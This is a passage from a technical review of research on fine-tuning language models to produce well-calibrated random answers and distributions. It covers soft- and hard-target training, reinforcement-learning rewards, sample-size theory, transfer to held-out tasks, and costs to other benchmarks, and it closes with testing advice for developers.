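### Full probabilities or sampled answers

Baldelli and colleagues also developed two forms of training for prompts that name a mathematical distribution and its parameters. They trained on 1,988 such prompts from 24 families of distributions, including bell curves and binomials. For continuous distributions, they replaced the range with a finite list of decimal numbers and gave each number the probability of the interval around it.

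The first form, which they call soft-target training, turns the probabilities of whole answers into a target for every token. Take a model that writes the numbers from 1 to 10 digit by digit. Two of the ten answers begin with "1", so the first token should be "1" with a probability of 0.2 and each of the other digits from 2 to 9 with a probability of 0.1. After "1", the end token and "0" should each have a probability of 0.5. In general, if s is the text of the answer so far and v a possible next token, the target is

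q(v | s) = (total probability of answers that begin with s, v) / (total probability of answers that begin with s)

At each training step, the software draws an answer from the target distribution. At every token of that answer, it computes the KL divergence between the target's next-token probabilities and the model's, then averages the results.

This looks different from the 2024 loss but has the same optimum. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole answers splits into a sum over all the possible beginnings of an answer:

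D(q ‖ p) = Σ_s q(s) × D( q(· | s) ‖ p(· | s) )

where q(s) is the probability that an answer drawn from the target begins with s. No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only when the model has the right probabilities after every beginning. Drawing answers and averaging along them estimates this sum. The average divides by the length of the answer, which changes how much each term counts but not the point at which they all reach zero.

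The second form, hard-target training, uses only the drawn answers. The same prompt might be paired with 7 in one example and 3 in the next. Each example raises the probability of one answer, and over many draws these effects cancel out when the model's probabilities are close to the target's. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so it needs no special software, but each example carries much less information. Baldelli and colleagues trained the model on 32 draws for every prompt.

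In their formula, the hard-target loss also divides by the length of each answer, and here the division does shift the optimum slightly towards short answers. For numbers from 1 to 10 written in digits, 10 would have a probability of 6.9% instead of 10%. The effect should be small when the answers to a prompt have similar lengths.

Both forms of training used LoRA with a rank of 16 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Soft-target training took 189 steps and hard-target training took 1,988, so a difference in their results could come from the number of steps rather than the type of target. Baldelli and colleagues therefore also ran soft-target training for 2,016 steps on four models. The table shows results for the families of distributions used in training, but with new parameters, such as a bell curve with a different centre. Each figure is the distance from the target distribution divided by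 the target's width, as in the temperature tests.

| | Before | Soft, 189 steps | Soft, 2,016 steps | Hard, 1,988 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.362 | 0.287 | 0.110 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.044 | 0.053 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.269 | 0.149 | 0.070 | 0.086 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.773 | 0.064 | 0.034 | 0.048 |

At similar numbers of steps, the differences between soft-target and hard-target training are within the margin of error. Except on the smallest model, soft-target training gets much of the improvement in a tenth of the steps, which typically takes under two minutes on four GPUs. Hard-target training might also be quick, but nobody has run it for only 189 steps. Soft targets make sense when a developer knows the probabilities, and hard targets when the developer has only examples.

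### Rewarding the answers that come up too rarely

Arabi and colleagues train on the model's own answers instead, because training on target probabilities damaged their model's general abilities. They use a standard form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers the same prompt many times, each answer gets a reward, and the software subtracts the group's average from each reward. A single score for the evenness of the whole group would be useless, because every answer would get the same reward and subtracting the average would leave zero.

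They therefore compare each answer y with the other answers in its group:

reward(y) = 2 × [q(y) − share of the other answers that are also y]

In the running example, a five would get a reward of about 2 × (0.1 − 0.6) = −1.0, and any other number would get about 2 × (0.1 − 0.044) = +0.11. Before the software subtracts the average reward, the expected update reduces the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the target's, Σ [p(y) − q(y)]², which is zero only when the two distributions match. Subtracting the average also pushes the model slightly towards fewer different answers, which shifts its distribution by at most 0.016 in total variation distance for groups of 64.

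In one test, the prompt described a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave heads a probability of 67.8% before training and 4.1% afterwards, a large improvement but still about eight times the target. A weakness of the method compared with cross-entropy is that it can only reward answers the model actually gives during training.

### How many examples it takes

A developer who knows the target probabilities can put them directly into the loss. When the target is a population of people or texts, the developer has only a sample. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) examines how the size of that sample affects the spread of a model's answers.

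They measure spread by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

C(p) = Σ p(y)²

A fair draw from ten numbers has a collision probability of 0.1, and the model that favours five has 0.38. The ratio of the two, 3.8, shows that the model is too narrow. A ratio below 1 would mean that it is too spread out. Their main theorem limits the gap between model and target:

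|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √D(q ‖ p)

In the proof, a collision is an event defined on a pair of answers. Its probability under two distributions over pairs can differ by at most the total variation distance between them. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the square root of half the KL divergence. A pair of independent answers has twice the KL divergence of a single answer, so the collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the single-answer KL divergence.

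In the running example the gap is 0.28, far below the limit of √0.55 = 0.74. The theorem guarantees a gap of 0.05 or less only if the KL divergence is at most 0.0025. It therefore ensures the right spread once a model fits the target almost perfectly, but the limit is too loose to be of much use for a partly trained model.

To explain what happens with small samples, Skobelev and colleagues imagine repeating the training many times with fresh data. Let b(y) be the difference between the model's average probability for an answer and the target's. The expected gap is then

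E[C(p)] − C(q) = variance between runs + Σ b(y)² + 2 Σ q(y) b(y)

The first two terms can't be negative, so they make the model too narrow. Suppose a model copied ten rolls of a fair ten-sided die exactly. Some numbers would be missing and others would appear twice or more, so its expected collision probability would be 0.19 instead of the 0.1 of a fair die. With 200 rolls it would be 0.105.

The third term can be negative if the model starts out more evenly spread than the target. For example, if the target is a 70/30 split and the model is still at 50/50, the second term is 0.08 and the third is −0.16, so the model is too spread out by 0.08. For a uniform target, the third term is zero as long as the model gives only valid answers, so errors can only make the model's distribution too narrow.

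Skobelev and colleagues tested this on three large opinion surveys: the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. They gave four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters a question and a description of a respondent, and trained them on real people's answers. Before training, three of the models were too narrow on every survey, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1, but small amounts of training made it worse, raising its ratio on the General Social Survey to 2.22. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the right ratio on all three surveys. For the General Social Survey, which has 376 questions, that is only about eight answers per question.

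A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give answers in the wrong proportions. If it answers yes 70% of the time when people answer no 70% of the time, its collision probability is exactly right. Total variation distance measures this error. Its median fell from between 0.32 and 0.76 before training to between 0.06 and 0.11 after training on the full sets of 1.5 to 4.7 million answers. So a few thousand examples may be enough to correct the spread, but getting the proportions right can take many more.

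The last experiment used Python solutions to programming problems. Exact repeats are too rare there to be worth counting, so Skobelev and colleagues measured how similar the programs were in structure, using the same problems before and after training.

| | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 |

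Before training, both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than human programmers did, and training reduced that variety. The comparison includes only programs that Python can parse, which made up 13.5% of Qwen3.5-4B's output before training and 89.7% afterwards. Its starting ratio therefore describes only a small part of what it wrote.

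## Testing whether the gain carries over to other tasks, and what it costs

Fine-tuning is much more useful if training on a few kinds of random request also spreads out the model's answers to other kinds. A developer who has to train the model separately for each kind might as well use a program to pick from a list of options.

### Leaving one task out

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gain carries over using six tasks: first names, countries, fruits, dates, numbers and occupations. Each task had one or more prompts, such as requests for a random country in Africa, a prime number between 1 and 50, or an occupation beginning with A. They trained each model on five tasks and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each task in turn. The table shows the average coverage per prompt for the starting model and for a model trained only on the other five tasks.

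| Held-out task | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 225 → 493 | 129 → 426 | 170 → 346 |
| Countries | 44.0 → 71.5 | 17.8 → 43.0 | 23.3 → 53.3 |
| Fruits | 46.0 → 64.0 | 45.0 → 60.5 | 20.5 → 62.0 |
| Dates | 22.7 → 22.5 | 14.3 → 22.5 | 18.5 → 23.0 |
| Numbers | 29.3 → 32.0 | 10.0 → 31.9 | 16.0 → 31.0 |
| Occupations | 180.3 → 305 | 192.7 → 313.3 | 51.7 → 148 |

Coverage rose in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The exception is Mistral on dates, where there may have been little room to improve because June has only 30 days. Mistral produced about as many different names after training on the other five tasks (493) as after training on names alone (479). Gemma and Llama-2 did somewhat worse.

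Coverage makes these results look better than they are. Gemma's average entropy for countries rose from 1.58 to 2.59, which is an increase from about 5 to about 13 effective choices, so most of its 53 countries must still have been rare. Coverage also counts wrong answers. Mistral gave an average of 71.5 different countries per prompt, but Africa, the continent with the most, has 54. Unless some prompts allowed any country in the world, Mistral must have given wrong answers or several spellings of the same name. (Entropy can't settle this for Mistral, because the paper's table of held-out entropies repeats Llama-2's figures in Mistral's column.)

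For countries and fruits, models that had also trained on the task itself had clearly higher entropy, so a developer who can write a good list should still train on it. Writing a good list isn't always easy. Zhang and colleagues could think of only 17 occupations beginning with A. With occupations held out of training, Llama-2 generated "Aromatherapist" and Mistral generated "Agronomist", neither of which was on the list.

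### Fictional biographies

A more realistic test is to have the model invent people for a dataset. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2 on all six tasks and had it write 1,000 short biographies of fictional notable people, each with a name, gender, date and place of birth, profession and achievement. They also trained a separate copy on 210 program-generated sets of attributes, roughly balanced by gender, birth year and birthplace.

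| Per 1,000 biographies | Starting model | Six-task training | Balanced attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest first name | Evelyn, 284 | Luna, 32 | Hava, 14 |
| Women | 966 | 762 | 487 |
| Commonest birth year | 1985, 764 | 1985, 211 | 1921, 39 |
| Commonest birthplace | Paris, 305 | Mumbai, 35 | Choloma, 16 |
| Commonest profession | Astronaut, 211 | Astronaut, 96 | Architect, 140 |

After the six-task training, "Evelyn" appeared only 11 times, and coverage more than doubled for most attributes. The wording of the achievements also became more varied, although the training contained no long texts. But 76.2% of the people were still women (none of the six tasks involved choosing a gender), and more than a fifth were born in 1985.

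Training on balanced attributes corrected both, but it trains the model directly for the task, so it no longer tests transfer. The training didn't balance professions, and architects made up 14% of the result.

A model trained to give more varied answers can also reproduce details of real people. The paper shows five biographies written by the model trained on six tasks. One describes Robert Chomsky, a linguist born on 7 December 1928 who developed generative grammar. These details match Noam Chomsky's, but the first name and birthplace are different.

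### Repeating the test on newer models

Baldelli and colleagues repeated the leave-one-out test on four newer models, using the 2024 data and loss function. They measured how evenly each model spread its answers over the listed options (entropy as a share of its maximum) and how often it gave a listed answer.

| | Evenness, starting model | Evenness, task held out | Valid rate, starting model | Valid rate, task held out |
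|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.24 | 0.70 | 75.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.30 | 0.81 | 79.5% | 72.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.20 | 0.82 | 91.0% | 73.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.57 | 0.79 | 72.5% | 69.6% |

The gain in evenness clearly carries over, though these scores are below the 0.95 or more the same models reached on tasks they had trained on. The gap varies by task. When tested on a task left out of its training, Qwen3-14B scored 0.99 on dates and 0.97 on numbers, but 0.85 on countries, 0.73 on fruits and 0.64 on occupations.

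The valid rate fell in all four models, but an answer counts as valid only if it is on the task's list, and two of the six tasks, presumably names (200 entries) and occupations, have incomplete lists. "Agronomist", for example, is a good answer but counts as invalid because it is not listed. According to Baldelli and colleagues, the lists for the other four tasks are complete, so an unlisted answer there is a mistake. The published averages combine all six tasks, so we can't tell how much of Gemma's drop of 18 percentage points is error. The KL divergence from the target, which increases with both unevenness and unlisted answers, fell in every model, including from 36.7 to 2.1 in Gemma.

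### Requests for unequal probabilities

The 2024 recipe does less well when the prompt specifies a distribution that isn't uniform. Baldelli and colleagues tested it on 12 families of distributions, including biased coins and mixtures of bell curves. For Qwen3-14B, the distance from the target distribution, as a share of that distribution's width, fell from 0.246 to 0.196 with the 2024 recipe and to 0.097 with soft-target training on other mathematical distributions. For GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 0.635 to 0.559 with the 2024 recipe and to 0.149 with soft targets.

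This is likely because every target in the 2024 data is uniform. A model can fit them all by treating valid answers equally, without learning to make one more likely than another. If it applied that rule to a coin that should land heads 10% of the time, it would give heads half the time, a total variation distance of 0.4 from the target. More training on the same data wouldn't help, and the 2024 recipe already had about seven times as many steps as the soft-target training.

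Results from Arabi and colleagues support this explanation. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with the 2024 loss but used unequal targets, such as binomial distributions. On five families of distributions absent from the training data, the median excess TV fell from 0.589 to 0.406. On new parameters for most of the families in the training data, it fell from 0.483 to 0.094. So the loss can teach unequal probabilities when the data contain them.

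### Training on numbers, testing on words

Baldelli and colleagues also tested transfer in the opposite direction. They trained their own models only on numbers from mathematical distributions, and the versions trained with soft targets still reached an evenness of 0.62 to 0.83 on the six tasks from 2024. Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B scored higher than their leave-one-out versions, and the other two models scored lower. The largest shortfall was on dates, where Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.36, compared with 0.75 for its leave-one-out version.

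They then gave 12 models 102 requests such as "Name a random city", 100 times each, and counted the different answers. They also ran NoveltyBench, a set of 1,100 prompts that includes requests from real users. Each model answers every prompt ten times. One program groups answers that are essentially the same, and another rates their quality. The utility score counts only the first answer in each group, so repetition and poor quality both lower it. The table shows six of the models before and after soft-target training.

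| | Different answers per 100 | NoveltyBench utility |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11 → 49 | 3.39 → 4.10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6 → 40 | 2.27 → 2.86 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36 → 73 | 3.79 → 2.18 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 57 → 45 | 2.64 → 1.65 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53 → 18 | 2.56 → 2.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36 → 19 | 3.39 → 3.13 |

Utility fell only for the last four models. The other eight improved, and the largest gains were in the medium and large Qwen and Gemma models, but even their answers were often still far from uniform. When asked for a random day of the week, Qwen3-14B answered Wednesday 80% of the time before training and about 40% afterwards, compared with 14% for a uniform choice.

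GPT-OSS-20B became more varied and less useful. The version with hard-target training suggested a "Honda Escape Hybrid Convertible", which doesn't exist, when asked for the best car of 2023. Some models also varied their answers when only certain ones were correct. After soft-target training, Qwen3-14B once named Lagos as the capital of Nigeria. A single example doesn't show that such errors became more common, but the risk is plausible. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work which found that current methods can't limit the diversity they preserve to cases where it is useful.

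Zhao and colleagues tested position bias with medical quiz questions and got mixed results. For Qwen3-14B, soft-target training reduced the distance from an even spread over A, B, C and D from 0.284 to 0.184, and every question was still complete. GPT-OSS-20B reached 0.061, but only 21% of its outputs were complete questions, compared with 100% before training, so measuring only the balance of the answers would have made the worse model look better.

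### Training on more than 90 tasks

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained on a much wider range of data, with more than 90 tasks made from over 40 sources, including survey answers, poems and random draws. They kept some sources for testing. Each training example is a description of the task followed by several outputs in random order, and the model learns to predict each output from the text before it. For the first output, it usually has only the description to go on, so it has to spread its probability over all the outputs that fit. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones.

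They started from base models, whereas the 2024 work started from instruction-tuned ones. On 22 tasks with answers that a program can check, they counted the different valid answers in 100 attempts. Given only a description of the task, their version of Gemma 3 12B produced 40.5, compared with 6.2 for Google's instruction-tuned version. Their versions of Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B produced 32.2 and 37.4, also well above the base and instruction-tuned versions.

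The base models struggled mostly with following the request. When the prompt also included three examples, they averaged 44.2 different valid answers, compared with 49.2 for the new models and 20.7 for the instruction-tuned models. On open-ended prompts from NoveltyBench, where people judged validity, the new Gemma model gave more different valid answers than the base or instruction-tuned version. On a second set of prompts it did no better than the base model, partly because it often failed to meet requirements such as "in five words".

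### Whether the training restores lost diversity

Zhang and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can make a model's answers more diverse, but not that it restores what instruction tuning removed. They compared their tuned models only with the models they started from. To show restoration, they would have to measure the base model's distribution and find that the new training moves the instruction-tuned model back towards it.

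For random numbers, fine-tuning probably teaches the model a new distribution rather than restoring one its base model had. The training target was uniform, with each number given a tenth of the time, whereas most of the base models that Ansari measured already favoured 7. For names, the training list came from US birth records, not from the base model.

Sorensen and colleagues did include base models in their comparisons. They measured how closely the models' probabilities matched known distributions, mostly of people's answers, on seven datasets that were not in the training data. Across three models and seven datasets, the trained model came closer to the target than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and did worse in one. When they started from the instruction-tuned weights instead, training reduced the average divergence from 0.228 to 0.069. Training from the base weights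 also reached 0.069, while the base models themselves averaged 0.083. Instruction tuning evidently doesn't prevent a model from learning to match a distribution later. But divergence here measures distance from the target, so the result doesn't show that training restores the base model's distribution.

### What the training costs

After training on all six tasks, the three models from 2024 scored about the same as before on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended chat problems whose answers another language model grades. This suggests that the training did little harm to ordinary conversation, but a test with only 80 problems could easily miss a moderate loss in one skill.

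Baldelli and colleagues found such a loss in arithmetic. They used 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, to estimate each model's score on the full set. The average over their 12 models fell from 0.494 to 0.321 after soft-target training and to 0.414 after hard-target training. With more flexible scoring, the average fell from 0.645 to 0.529 and 0.551 respectively, so strict scoring doesn't explain the whole loss. They suggest that the models learned to answer briefly because every training answer was a number without any reasoning, but they did not test this.

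Training did less harm to other abilities. Average scores on two tests of common sense rose slightly, and 11 of the 12 models predicted ordinary text as well as before or better after soft-target training. The training therefore probably did not just flatten all the models' probabilities. The overall effect varied by model, with the average over the whole set of tests rising from 0.682 to 0.719 for Qwen3-14B and falling from 0.463 to 0.332 for GPT-OSS-20B.

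These losses don't contradict the MT-Bench result, because Baldelli and colleagues trained on different data, with a higher LoRA rank and four times the learning rate. The experiment by Arabi and colleagues is closer, since it used the 2024 loss, and it caused severe damage. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 58.4% to 48.2%, and its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 51.2% to 28.1%. Their reinforcement learning method left both scores almost unchanged and did slightly better on new families of distributions, with an excess TV of 0.376, though in a later experiment with opinion surveys it lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points. But their model was much smaller than the 2024 models, and their data and settings were different. The 2024 loss can do harm, and nobody has shown which part of the 2024 recipe, if any, prevents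 it.

A developer should therefore test each tuned model against its own starting model before using it:

- Leave at least one task that resembles the intended use out of the training, and measure the skew on that task. Scores on trained prompts are too optimistic.
- Make each request in a fresh conversation, with the temperature and wording that users will have. Report the valid rate next to the evenness, and read a sample of the unlisted answers to see whether they are new or wrong.
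- If users will ask for unequal probabilities, test some, such as a coin that should land heads 10% of the time.
- For records with several attributes, check each attribute separately. Names can become varied while gender stays skewed.
- Ask factual questions with only a few correct answers, and count the errors before and after training.
- Run tests of arithmetic and instruction-following, and let the model write out its reasoning if it will do so in use. If the output has a fixed format, count how often the model still produces it.
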